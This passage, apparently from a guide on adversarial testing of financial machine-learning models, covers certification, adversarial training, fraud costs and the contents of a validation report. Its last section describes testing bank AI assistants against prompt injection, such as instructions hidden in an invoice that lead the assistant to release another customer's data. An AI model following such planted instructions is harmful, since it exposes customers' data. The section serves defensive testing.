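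Exact proofs are rarely practical for large neural networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the model with a vote. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original model on each and returns the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the shift mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much.

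Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the guarantee extends. With two possible answers, no change with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability of the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the same answer, R is 0.64.

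Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the tester sets that chance at 0.1%, σ is 0.5, and every noisy copy gets the same answer. Then 1,000 copies give a guaranteed radius of 1.23, and 100,000 give 1.91. A wide guarantee can require 100,000 runs of the model for one input.

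Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes with a length below 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in an image, moves each value by about a third of one of its 255 levels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified limits are typically below what people can see, so a forger could exceed them without anyone noticing.

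The guarantee also applies to the vote, not the original model, so a bank that wants it has to use the slower, noisier system for real decisions. Ordinary noise treats every field alike, which is a poor fit for loan data. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that certify a different range for each input, which would suit an application form better.

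### What a proof leaves open

A proof applies only to changes within its stated budget. A certificate for income changes of up to 0.10 standard deviations, or £2,000 in the lending example, does not cover an applicant whose forged payslip adds £5,000. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and notes that an attacker needs only one route that the defence does not cover. For instance, a proof about a face-matching model does not stop a criminal from replacing the camera feed.

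Carlini and colleagues add that proofs generally cover only the inputs that the tester checked, so certifying 1,000 old loan applications does not certify new ones. A lender with a fast enough method could reduce this problem by certifying each application as it arrives. If no change of up to £2,000 in the stated income would alter the decision, an applicant who lied by less than that would have got the same decision by telling the truth. The lender could then send only the uncertified approvals to someone who checks payslips.

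A decision can be certified as robust and still be wrong. For example, a model that refuses every applicant is provably robust to input changes of any size. A validator therefore still needs ordinary accuracy figures, as well as attacks to test the large changes that no proof covers.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are writing a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, covering both proofs and statistical tests. The first part, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), surveys existing methods. The second, a standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. These methods can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A validator should report an inconclusive result as inconclusive, because a solver that ran out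 of time has not shown that the model is safe.

The third part covers statistical methods. The December 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) would require developers to set and justify robustness thresholds and to test each part of the model's intended domain against them. Much of the draft concerns disturbances that a system is "likely to encounter", such as background noise in a recording. This approach suits accidental disturbances better than attacks, but the draft has a separate clause on measuring adversarial robustness.

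The draft also warns that moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical precision and therefore its robustness. A bank that proves a property of a model in the laboratory and then deploys a compressed version has to check the deployed version too. The series covers only neural networks, so it gives no direct guidance on the boosted trees used for many credit and fraud decisions.

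## What attacks and defences cost the institution and its customers

To turn an attack success rate into a sum of money, a bank has to know how many people attack and what each success costs. For a loan, lenders usually start from the expected loss:

expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default.

Exposure at default is what the borrower owes when payments stop, and loss given default is the share of it that the lender never recovers. Suppose an applicant for a £10,000 loan has a 70% chance of defaulting on the full amount, and the lender would lose 60% of that if she defaults. The expected loss is £4,200. She lies about her income, and the model puts her probability of default at 5%. The lender therefore calculates an expected loss of £300 and approves a loan on which it will lose £4,000 on average, after counting £200 of expected interest.

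The attack changes the model's estimate of the first term, but the true probability is still 70%. To estimate the damage, a validator therefore needs the probability from before the attack or, better, the outcomes of similar loans. If N people attack in a year and a share s of them succeed, the lender loses

N × s × the average loss per success.

This is how 200 attackers cost the lender £480,000 in the earlier example. A validator who instead added up the model's estimates of expected loss after the attack would conclude that the loan book had become safer.

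### A 5% rise in expected loss

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network trained on an unnamed credit dataset. The attacker knew the whole model and could change each standardised feature by up to 0.05. The table shows the effect of a ten-step projected gradient descent attack. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays.

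| Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 74.3% |
| Expected loss (notional units) | 15,071 | 15,841 (+5.1%) |
| Value at risk, 95% | 37,376 | 38,141 (+2.0%) |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | 53,814 | 54,192 (+0.7%) |

Value at risk is the loss that only the worst 5% of cases exceed, and expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases.

Baviskar calculated the expected loss behind the 5% figure from the model's own default probabilities, after an attack that pushed its prediction for every borrower towards the wrong answer. Most borrowers repay, so the attack mostly made good borrowers look risky, which raised the average predicted probability of default. The paper's calibration results fit this explanation, since the highest predicted probabilities under attack exceeded the actual default rates. Dishonest applicants would push their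 predicted probabilities down, so the 5% is not money that the lender would lose to fraud.

Adversarial training raised AUC slightly, to 0.743 without an attack and 0.666 with one. The attack still lowered AUC by about 0.077, the same as before the training, so the model was no more resistant by this measure. But its predicted probabilities became more reliable under attack, with the average gap between predicted and actual rates falling from 8 percentage points to 3.

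### Do attacks do more damage in stressed markets?

In a second paper, Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, compared Lending Club loans from calm and volatile periods in 2014 and 2015. The dividing line was the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares: below 15 was calm and above 20 was stressed. Each period had its own boosted-tree model and 2,000 test loans. The paper defines a risk amplification factor as

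fall in AUC under attack in the stressed period ÷ fall in AUC under attack in the calm period.

Attacks reduced AUC by 0.0877 in the stressed period and 0.0446 in the calm one, and this ratio of 1.97 is the basis for the claim that stress nearly doubles the impact of an attack. Other measures in the same paper do not support the claim. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in the stressed period and 40 in the calm one, while expected loss rose by 198% and 213%, respectively. Value at risk hardly changed in either period.

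The tripling of expected loss has the same problem as the 5% rise. In the calm period, the attacked model misclassified 40.6% of loans, but only 17.4% of all loans defaulted. Even if the model missed every default, more than half of its mistakes must have been labelling good borrowers as bad.

A more basic reason to doubt the data is that both models had an AUC of 1.0000 before the attack, which is implausibly high for predicting loan repayment. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), an audit of public credit datasets by the company zypl.ai, obtained 0.66 to 0.70 on a cleaned set of Lending Club loans. It also shows how a perfect score can arise. In data from the European lender Bondora, 30 columns recorded after the outcome gave an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the information available at application. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes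 that including the total amount repaid makes accuracy in the high 90s possible on Lending Club data. If Baviskar's models used such columns, the attack altered information that does not exist when someone applies for a loan.

The calm model also had 64% more data than the stressed one, so the difference may come from the training data rather than the economy. The attack found a direction by moving each feature by 0.0001 and measuring the change in the score. Steps that small rarely cross a tree's threshold, so most features would have appeared to have no effect. One set of reported error rates is impossible as described. A cutoff that flags the riskiest 10% of calm-period loans is reported to miss 2.9% of defaults, but with 17.4% of loans defaulting, it must miss at least 42%.

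Baviskar reasonably suggests that in a downturn more applicants may score close to the cutoff, where small changes reverse decisions. A lender could check this by keeping one model fixed and attacking applications from different years, including at least one recession year. The 2014–15 data do not cover a recession.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to make the average error on past records as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each record's error with the largest error an attacker could cause:

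minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximization is an attack, which the training program repeats as the model changes. The outer minimization adjusts the model to do better on the attacked records.

For a linear score, the worst shift can be calculated exactly, and in the three-feature example it is 0.30 at a budget of 0.12. Adversarial training therefore tries to classify each past borrower correctly with a margin of 0.30. It can do this partly by reducing the weights on the features that applicants can change, but the score then makes less use of the information those features provide about honest applicants.

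Other models need an approximate search, which takes computing time. If each training step includes a ten-step gradient attack, the program calculates eleven gradients instead of one. A credit model that trained in ten minutes would take nearly two hours, which is no obstacle for a bank, but the same elevenfold increase could be an obstacle for a large document-reading model.

The search also has to be able to reach the full budget. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) set a training budget of 0.3 standard deviations but took ten steps of 0.01, so no feature could move by more than 0.10. They acknowledge this, and their hardened models still did much better when attacked at 0.3. The models predicted whether someone earns over $50,000 rather than making a credit decision, but the census-type data they used contains similar personal information.

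*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used data on loans from Lending Club and a second lender, Prosper. The attacker could change only what an applicant might influence, such as stated income, debt relative to income and the purpose of the loan. The table gives AUC for the loans and balanced accuracy (the share of each group classified correctly, averaged across groups) for the income data.

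| Data and model | Ordinary performance, before → after hardening | Under attack, before → after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 76.5% → 74.0% | 64.1% → 71.9% |
| Income, neural network | 78.3% → 77.5% | 62.8% → 74.2% |
| Lending Club, neural network | 0.901 → 0.895 | 0.872 → 0.959 |
| Prosper, neural network | 0.698 → 0.703 | 0.587 → 0.822 |

On both loan datasets, the hardened network did better on attacked loans than on unaltered ones. Resistance to the attack cannot explain this, since it would at best restore the ordinary score. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the network partly learned to recognise the attack's fixed-size changes. Because the attack aimed to make defaulters look like good borrowers, those changes were a sign of a bad loan. An applicant who overstated her income by a different amount might not leave the same sign.

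The gains also carried over poorly to other attacks. When random corruption replaced some values with extreme ones, the Lending Club network's AUC was 0.855 before hardening and 0.854 after. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results, so Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it to lenders who do not know which attack to expect.

A model's decisions can also change substantially when its AUC barely does. Training with the one-step gradient attack lowered the Lending Club network's AUC on unaltered loans only from 0.901 to 0.897 and raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 84.8%. But it also reduced the share of defaults the network caught at the same cutoff from 77.3% to 68.4%. A lender that hardened its model this way and left the cutoff alone would have approved many more bad loans. Defending against stronger attacks can also reduce accuracy more. In the loan benchmark by Simonetto and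 colleagues, one network's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points after hardening.

### Other ways to harden a scoring model

Gradient-based adversarial training does not work on decision trees, but a lender can change how it chooses their splits. Suppose a split on stated income misclassifies 10 of 100 past borrowers, and a split on a credit-bureau figure misclassifies 14. Ordinary training chooses income. If nine of the bad borrowers it classifies correctly are close enough to the threshold to cross it by overstating their income, that split could make 19 mistakes under attack. Robust training then chooses the bureau figure, which makes four more mistakes per 100 borrowers than income does when nobody lies.

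*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced adversarially robust training for single and boosted decision trees. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a method about a hundred times faster than the earlier state of the art. The method has a setting that trades accuracy for regular users against robustness to attackers, and changing it does not affect the running time. A lender can therefore train several versions and compare how many mistakes each makes for regular users.

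Monotonic constraints force the score to move in only one direction as a feature changes, for example never to fall when income rises. An applicant can still overstate her income, but she can no longer raise her score by claiming a lower income or a shorter time in the job, so the lender knows which lies to look for. The constraints also make testing easy. If the score is monotonic in every feature the applicant can alter, and she can alter each independently, the worst case within the budget is the record with every feature at its most favourable limit, and one run of the model gives its exact score. The constraints should reduce accuracy only slightly if the real relationships run in one direction, and a lender can measure the loss by training the same model with and without them.

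Sometimes the cheapest defence is to drop a feature. Niewzwaag and colleagues left out length of employment because it was only weakly related to repayment. In their data, 18.4% of borrowers with ten or more years in their job defaulted, compared with 20.7% of those with less than a year. A lender with similar data would lose little by removing a field that applicants can easily falsify. Income is a better candidate for verification, because removing it would probably cost the lender much more.

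### Which customers bear the cost

Hardening can affect honest applicants. Suppose the lender keeps its three-feature score but raises the cutoff by 0.30 to allow for possible lies. It now refuses honest applicants who would have passed by less than 0.30. If this group includes 4% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, the self-employed are two and a half times as likely to lose a loan because of the higher cutoff.

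Rivas and Frank measured such differences between men and women. Without an attack, the share of men their logistic regression predicted to have a high income was 19.0 percentage points higher than the share of women. The attack widened the gap to 23.9 points. Hardening reduced the attack's effect to 0.7 points but barely changed the gap without an attack, which was still 18.5 points.

Hardening may also have widened a gap between men and women whose records nobody had altered. Among people who earned over $50,000, the model correctly identified men more often than women, by 12.2 percentage points before hardening and 17.3 after. The neural network's gap grew only from 8.0 to 8.7. These figures are averages of three runs that varied by four or five points, so they give a lender reason to check its own model but are not evidence of a general effect.

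Rivas and Frank then added to the training a limit on the difference between the sexes. At one setting, this halved the logistic regression's gap on unaltered records, but mostly by lowering the men's rate, which fell by 8.4 points while the women's rose by 1.0. Balanced accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 69.1%. In lending, the same pattern would mean refusing more men without approving many more women.

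*To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training of image classifiers tends to make hard-to-recognise categories even harder to recognise, and *GF-Score* (2026) cites differences in robust accuracy of more than 30 percentage points between image categories. These findings concern objects rather than customers, but applicants with short or unusual credit histories are also hard to classify, so a validator should report results for them separately.

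Verification also burdens honest applicants. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants submit forged payslips, and a check flags 90% of the forgeries and 3% of the genuine payslips. It flags 90 forgers and 297 honest applicants, so about three in four of those flagged are honest. Some will find another document, some will wait longer for the money and others will give up. People without regular payslips, such as freelancers and those paid in cash, may have trouble even if the check makes no mistakes. Getting income data directly from payroll systems spares most employees the paperwork but does not help people who have no employer.

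### When hardening is better value than verification

Hardening costs the lender money by making decisions slightly worse across all applications, while verification costs money through the checks themselves and the customers they drive away. For the lender that receives 100,000 applications a year and loses £4,000 to each successful attack, hardening might cut the attack success rate from 60% to 30% but cause 500 extra ordinary mistakes at £100 each. The lender could instead verify income for the 20,000 approvals that a lie might have changed. This would stop 90% of the attacks that now succeed and cost £160,000, assuming each check costs £5 and the lender loses 200 honest customers at £300 each.

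| | Harden the model | Verify income |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | £50,000 | £160,000 |
| Loss avoided per attacker | £1,200 | £2,160 |
| Net result with 20 attackers | −£26,000 | −£116,800 |
| Net result with 80 attackers | £46,000 | £12,800 |
| Net result with 200 attackers | £190,000 | £272,000 |

On these invented figures, neither measure pays for itself below 42 attackers. Hardening is better value from 42 to 114, and verification is better above that. If a payroll connection reduced the price of a check to £1 and drove nobody away, verification would cost £20,000 and be better value than hardening at any number of attackers. It would also work against lies of any size, whereas a hardened model resists only changes like those in its training. Verification would correct some honest mistakes in stated income too.

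The calculation covers only the lender's money. Good borrowers may have to take a more expensive loan elsewhere if the hardened model refuses them or if they give up on the income check. A lender that wants to include those costs needs to count both groups. Even if the average effect is small, the effect on the self-employed can be large.

The case for hardening is stronger when there is no reliable record to check an input against, or when a check costs more than the transaction is worth. A bank can confirm a salary with an employer before lending £10,000, but it cannot phone a customer about every £20 card payment. For a selfie check, it may need both hardening and a check on the source of the video. Confirming that the video comes from the phone's own camera stops a criminal from substituting another feed, but not from wearing make-up designed to fool the model.

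## What the validation report should contain

The people who approve a model usually did not see the adversarial testing, so they rely on the validator's report. An attack success rate of 8.4% means little to them unless they also know who the attacker was, what the attacker could change and how strong the attack was. No supervisor appears to have published a template for reporting such a test, and no bank appears to have published a full report of its own, so the structure described here is a proposal. It combines the general expectations for test reports in rules and guidance with precautions from the research on failed attacks.

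### What published texts ask for

Annex IV of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding list of contents. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's purpose, version and limitations, its accuracy for particular groups of people, the test data, and the metrics for robustness. The provider must also keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, but could supply all of this without describing an attacker.

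In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how selected banks manage the risks of AI models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes the good practices it found. Some of the banks ran adversarial tests or red-teaming exercises, which the authority considers especially important for high-risk and customer-facing models because they show the conditions under which a model stops performing as expected. But the paper mentions them only as examples of stress testing and describes no method. It also defines robustness as reaching the desired performance under real-world conditions, so a bank could call a model robust without testing it against attacks.

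The banks' standards in the review called for enough detail for an independent party to reproduce the work, including data sources, software versions, settings and the random seed. Most banks had documentation templates, which the model-risk function usually designed, and some asked for more detail for riskier models. A bank whose template varies by risk could add the adversarial test to the version for its highest-risk models.

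In March 2026 the authority released a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, developed with help from banks, insurers and capital-market firms under Project MindForge. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, it covers oversight, risk management (including inventories and materiality), controls over a system's life cycle, and the skills and resources a firm needs. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reports that the toolkit also contains case studies from leading institutions. The handbook follows the draft guidelines of November 2025, so a bank that uses it also has to check the final guidelines of October 2026.

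NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, sorts them by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A validator can use these categories as headings for a threat model, but still has to find out what an applicant to a particular lender can do.

| Part of the validation report | Closest basis in these texts |
|---|---|
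| System boundary and version | AI Act and Singapore's review |
| Threat model and its justification | AI Act, on foreseeable misuse; NIST for the terms |
| Fields the attacker can change | None |
| Constraints and budget | None |
| Attacks, settings and query limits | AI Act and Singapore's review, on test methods in general |
| Sample and how the validator drew it | AI Act and Singapore's review, on test data in general |
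| Success rates with intervals, by segment and budget | AI Act and Singapore's review, on ordinary performance by group |
| Checks on the attack | None |
| Examples reviewed by people who know the business | Singapore's review, on human feedback for generative AI |
| Loss estimates | None for attacks |
| Defences retested by adaptive attack | None |
| Limitations | AI Act and Singapore's review |
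| Findings and recommendations | Singapore's review |

The parts of the report that have no basis in these texts mostly concern the strength of the attack. A bank could follow the published guidance closely and still produce a report whose readers couldn't tell whether the model did well because it was robust or because the test was weak.

### The system and the attacker

An invented example shows what goes in each part of the report. A lender is about to introduce a boosted-tree model that decides on personal loans without human review. The validator takes 1,000 past applications that the model correctly declines, changes up to three fields in each, and gets the model to approve 84 of them.

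The report begins with the system boundary, because the same model can pass or fail depending on the rules and checks around it. The validator tested version 4.2 of the model together with a cutoff of 620 points, the application form's rules, and the rule that decides who has to send payslips. She did not test the payslip check itself. If the lender lowers the cutoff to 610, some applicants will need smaller lies to be approved, and the 8.4% figure will no longer apply.

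A version number has to identify the data, settings and trained model's weights as well as the code, as banks' version control did in the Singapore review. According to The Straits Times, the final Singapore guidelines call for an inventory that records each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. If the validation report cites the inventory entry, a reader can check whether the lender still uses the model for the purpose the validator tested.

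The threat model describes two attackers. One is an applicant who wants a loan but is too risky for this lender. She knows the questions on the form, sees only the decision, and can apply three times before the lender blocks her for a month. The other is a dishonest broker who has watched hundreds of applications succeed or fail and tells clients what to write. The validator cannot know how much the broker has learned, so she assumes the worst case, in which the broker has full knowledge of the model.

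She also gives the evidence for each assumption. The limit of three applications comes from the lender's rules, and the broker is based on two cases in the fraud team's files. Without it, a reader could not tell whether she chose these attackers because they were realistic or because they were easy to resist.

### What the attacker can change

The report should list every input to the model, including those the validator did not alter. This model has 40 inputs. The credit bureau supplies 31, the lender's own records supply 6, and the applicant states the other 3: her annual income, her time in her current job and her monthly housing costs. The validator altered only those 3. A colleague in the fraud team who reads the full list might object that an applicant can also change some bureau figures, for example by paying down a credit card for a month. A list of only the altered inputs would not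 prompt that objection.

The attack has a separate limit for each of the three fields. The lender asks for payslips when an applicant's stated income is more than 20% above the credit bureau's estimate, so the attack may raise income by up to 20%. Nobody checks how long the applicant has been in the job, so the attack may enter any length of time possible at the applicant's age. It may lower housing costs to the minimum the form accepts for the postcode. Stating the limits in pounds and months makes them easier to challenge than one distance in standard deviations, because a loan officer will know whether they are realistic.

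Lies in these three fields leave the applicant's true risk unchanged, so every approval the attack obtains is a mistake.

### The attack and the sample

For the broker, the validator used the model file to list the thresholds at which the score can change, then searched combinations of values on either side of them, with no limit on the number of trials. For the lone applicant, she wrote a program that submits three applications and receives only the decisions. It raises the stated income first, and changes the other two fields if that fails. The report gives the version of both programs, the random seed, the stopping rule, and what happened to altered applications that broke a rule of the form. Another validator should be able to reproduce the 84 reversals from this information.

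Finding 1,000 correct refusals is hard because a lender does not see what happens to people it declines. The validator started with past applicants whom version 4.2 would decline. She kept those who had later defaulted on a similar loan, whether this lender had made the loan under an older model or the credit bureau showed a default with another lender. She then drew 1,000 at random from the 5,200 people who remained.

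Everyone in this group had been approved by some lender, so the group probably contains too few very weak applicants and too many near the cutoff. The attack may therefore succeed less often among all the bad applicants the model declines.

The banks in the Singapore review chose test data to represent the full range of inputs a model would receive. An adversarial test needs a narrower sample, made up of applications the model refuses, because applicants don't lie to turn an approval into a refusal. The report has to describe this sample next to the result, or a reader may take 8.4% to be a share of all applications.

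### The results

The 84 reversals came from a sample, so the report needs a range for the success rate among all 5,200 people. The Wilson interval is a good choice. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of applications and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.084 and n = 1,000, the limits are 6.8% and 10.3%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here, but it fails when successes are rare. If an attack succeeded on none of 60 applications, the simpler formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 6.0%.

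| Applicants | Applications attacked | Approved after the attack | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 700 | 38 | 5.4% | 4.0% to 7.4% |
| Self-employed | 180 | 40 | 22.2% | 16.8% to 28.8% |
| No current job | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 2.3% to 10.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% | 6.8% to 10.3% |

The overall rate describes none of these groups well. The attack succeeds about four times as often against self-employed applicants as against salaried ones, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for applicants with no current job is too wide to show whether the attack succeeds more or less often against them than against salaried applicants. The validator should choose the groups before running the attack, because comparing twenty groups afterwards will probably turn up one that looks unusual by chance.

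The lone applicant with three attempts succeeded in 35 of the 1,000 cases (3.5%). The difference between that rate and 8.4% is roughly what the lender gains if it can keep brokers from learning how the model works.

The report should also contain a graph of the success rate against the budget. Here the horizontal axis is the largest permitted overstatement of income, and the limits on the other two fields stay the same. The curve starts at 1.9% because 19 applicants can succeed by lying only about their job and housing costs. It rises to 4.7% when applicants may overstate their income by 10%, and to 8.4% at 20%. It climbs steeply to 15.2% at 30% and has almost levelled off by 40%, at 16.8%.

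The curve becomes steep just beyond the limit the validator used. If the bureau overestimates someone's income by 8%, a claim 20% above the estimate is about 30% above their actual income. The lender's result therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the bureau's estimates, and a reader could not learn this from the 8.4% figure alone.

Most banks in the Singapore review set thresholds for acceptable performance, which developers and validators had to agree on and document. For an adversarial test, the report should also record when they agreed on the threshold, since anyone who has already seen the result can choose a threshold that it meets. It is better for the validator to write the threat model, because developers have an interest in assuming a weak attacker. Developers can still correct factual errors about the system.

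### Checks on the attack

This part shows that the validator looked for flaws in her own test. In the example, her first search reversed only 61 refusals. She then tried 100,000 random changes on each of the other 939 applications, and nine of those applications were approved. In all nine, the false entries had changed the ratio of housing costs to income, which the model calculates from two of the altered fields. Her search had ignored the thresholds for that ratio. After she added them, the search reversed 84 refusals, and random changes reversed no others.

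The report should include the failed first version. The next validator will then know where to look for the same fault, and readers can see that the check could find one. This gives them much more reason to trust the result than the statement "all checks passed" alone.

She also ran the search on a small model in which she had planted a weakness, and removed all the limits to confirm that the search could then reverse every refusal. For each check, the report gives her expected and actual results.

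### Examples for people who know the business

A few complete examples help managers understand the weakness. One applicant earned £24,000 and had been in her job for 5 months, and the model gave her 583 points. She reached 622 points by claiming an income of £27,900 and 26 months in the job, while reporting her true housing costs. The validator should pick such examples at random from the successful attacks, because the most dramatic ones are usually unrepresentative.

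The validator should show all the altered applications that succeeded to people who handle real applications. In this validation, two loan officers and a fraud analyst read the 84 altered applications, mixed with 84 ordinary ones, in the software they normally use. They agreed that a customer could have submitted any of the altered applications. They would have queried 19 of the altered applications and 6 of the ordinary ones. The validator still counted the 19 in her result because version 4.2 approves loans without anyone reading the application.

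### Losses and retested defences

Estimating the annual loss requires the number of attackers, which adversarial testing cannot measure. The fraud team estimates that 150 to 600 people a year who should be declined will lie on the form. Assuming each successful attack costs £4,000, based on the applicant's true risk of default rather than the model's estimate after the attack, a success rate of 8.4% gives an annual loss of about £50,000 to £202,000. Including the uncertainty in the success rate, given by its Wilson interval, widens the range to about £41,000 to £247,000.

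Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from not knowing how many attackers there are. A larger test sample would barely reduce it, but spending a month checking defaulted loans for false incomes might reduce it a lot. The estimate also assumes that attackers are distributed across the groups in the same proportions as applicants in the sample. If all the attackers were self-employed, the success rate would be 22.2% and the upper figure would exceed £500,000.

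When the developers propose a defence, the report should give the result of an attack designed for it. Suppose they suggest asking for payslips when the stated income is more than 10% above the bureau's estimate, instead of 20%. The quick test is to apply the new rule to the 84 successful applications. The rule catches 58, which suggests that it stops 69% of successful attacks.

But a broker would notice the change and advise clients to claim less income, so the validator repeats the search with the lower limit. The attack now succeeds 47 times, partly through bigger lies about housing costs and employment, so the rule stops only 44% of the attacks that used to work. Both figures assume that nobody forges a payslip.

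### Limitations, findings and recommendations

Each limitation is more useful if the validator says whether it probably raises or lowers the result. In the example, the sample contains too many applicants near the cutoff, which makes the success rate too high. Paying down a credit card for a month was not an option in the attack, which makes the rate too low. Assuming that the bureau's estimates are correct also makes the rate too low for anyone whose income the bureau overestimates.

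The validator also ran the attack on a copy of the model rather than through the lender's website. Some banks in the Singapore review tried unusual but plausible cases in the live environment before launch. The lender could do the same with a handful of the 84 applications, to confirm that no other part of the system stops them.

Many reports end with a finding like this one:

> The model is broadly robust but shows some sensitivity to adversarial inputs. Management should consider strengthening controls where appropriate.

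Nobody can check that finding or act on it. The evidence in the example supports a better one:

> Some applicants whom version 4.2 correctly declines can get approved by lying about their income, time in the job or housing costs. With income overstated by at most 20%, the attack reversed 84 of 1,000 correct refusals (8.4%, 95% interval 6.8% to 10.3%). Self-employed applicants made up 18% of the sample but 40 of the 84 reversals. The lender does not ask for proof of income when the overstatement is within 20%. The head of lending should lower the payslip trigger from 20% to 10% before launch and ask self-employed applicants for a tax return. The lower trigger alone would still leave 47 reversals. The validator has not yet tested the tax-return check but will do so before launch.

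The second finding includes a person, an action and a time, and half of the remedy is marked as untested. In the Singapore review, developers typically proposed such remedies and validators agreed to them before the bank deployed the system. The report should record any disagreement, because the people who approve the model may have to settle it.

### Fraud models

A report on a fraud model goes out of date sooner than most. According to the authority's review, banks have to update these models more often because fraudsters try to evade detection. Some banks let the model retrain itself on recent data, but do not let it change its own design or settings. A report may then describe a version that the bank replaced within weeks. The validator can instead save a fixed set of attacks, run them after every retraining, and report the range of results. She also has to repeat the full search from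 time to time, since the fixed set cannot reveal new weaknesses.

The test should cover a whole attempted theft rather than a single payment, because a fraudster usually needs several payments. Suppose he tries to steal £600 in four payments of £150, each payment has an 80% chance of getting through, and the bank blocks the account after the first refusal. If the chances are independent, he gets the whole £600 only 41% of the time, but he steals £354 on average, or 59% of what he wanted. A report could truthfully give his success rate as 80%, 41% or 59%. The average loss per attempted theft is the most useful figure to the bank, and the report should say how the validator calculated it.

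The list of alterable fields has to separate what the fraudster chooses, such as the amount, time and payee, from what the bank's software calculates from past payments. The query limit should be the number of refused payments before the bank blocks the card or account. There should be a separate limit for a gang that holds hundreds of stolen cards, because it can learn from all of them.

### Identity checks

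For a selfie check, the system boundary includes the phone app, the camera, the test for signs of a live person, the face matcher and any staff who review doubtful cases. The threat model should distinguish criminals who replace the camera feed from those who hold a mask or a screen in front of a real camera, because they face different defences.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers part of this report. It deals with attacks that someone presents to the camera, and it requires testers to report the error rate separately for each type of attack. A bank that averages its results over printed photographs and good silicone masks can make a weak system look strong by testing more photographs, because photographs are much easier to detect.

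As a baseline, the report also needs to state how often the system accepts an impostor who has altered nothing. It should give the number of people tested as well as the number of attempts, because a hundred attempts by one tester reveal little about everyone else. If an attack has a 3% chance of success per attempt and the app allows five attempts, retries could raise the chance of at least one success to as much as 14%. The chance will be lower if the same face tends to fail every time, so the validator should test complete sessions.

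Useful segments include skin tone, age, sex and type of phone. Testers need photographs of real people to test these segments. A few banks in the Singapore review required special approval before anyone collected biometric data to identify individuals. The report should record who approved the collection and how the testers obtained consent.

### Language-model assistants

The report has to identify the version of each component of a bank's AI assistant. These are usually an outside company's language model, the bank's instructions to it, a document search tool, and input and output filters. Some assistants also have tools that can change records or make payments. The vendor may change the model without telling the bank, so some banks in the Singapore review added a contract clause requiring notice.

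NIST's taxonomy separates direct attacks, which the user types to the model, from indirect prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in an invoice. The validator needs to cover both if the assistant reads customers' documents. A numerical limit on how much an attacker can change isn't useful for text, so she has to state other limits, such as how long the document can be, whether the instruction may be invisible, and how many messages the attacker can send. She should count an attack as successful when the assistant takes a prohibited action, such as releasing another customer's data, and not whenever it gives an odd reply.

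The same input can produce different replies, so the validator has to run each attack several times. Suppose she tries 50 hidden instructions 20 times each, and 40 of the 1,000 runs succeed. The success rate per run is 4% whether two instructions worked every time or 40 worked once each. In the first case, an attacker who finds the right wording has a reliable method, and the bank has two specific weaknesses to study. In the second, 80% of the instructions worked at least once, so an attacker could succeed with many different wordings by repeating them. The report should therefore give the results for each instruction as well as the total.

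Guidance on testing is more detailed for language models than for credit models. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers how much to test and how to set thresholds, and has a section on adversarial prompts. For several other risks, it separates tests of the final output from tests of components such as filters. This distinction is also useful in a validation report. An assistant may resist an attack only because one filter caught it, and the bank would then need to retest after any change to that filter.

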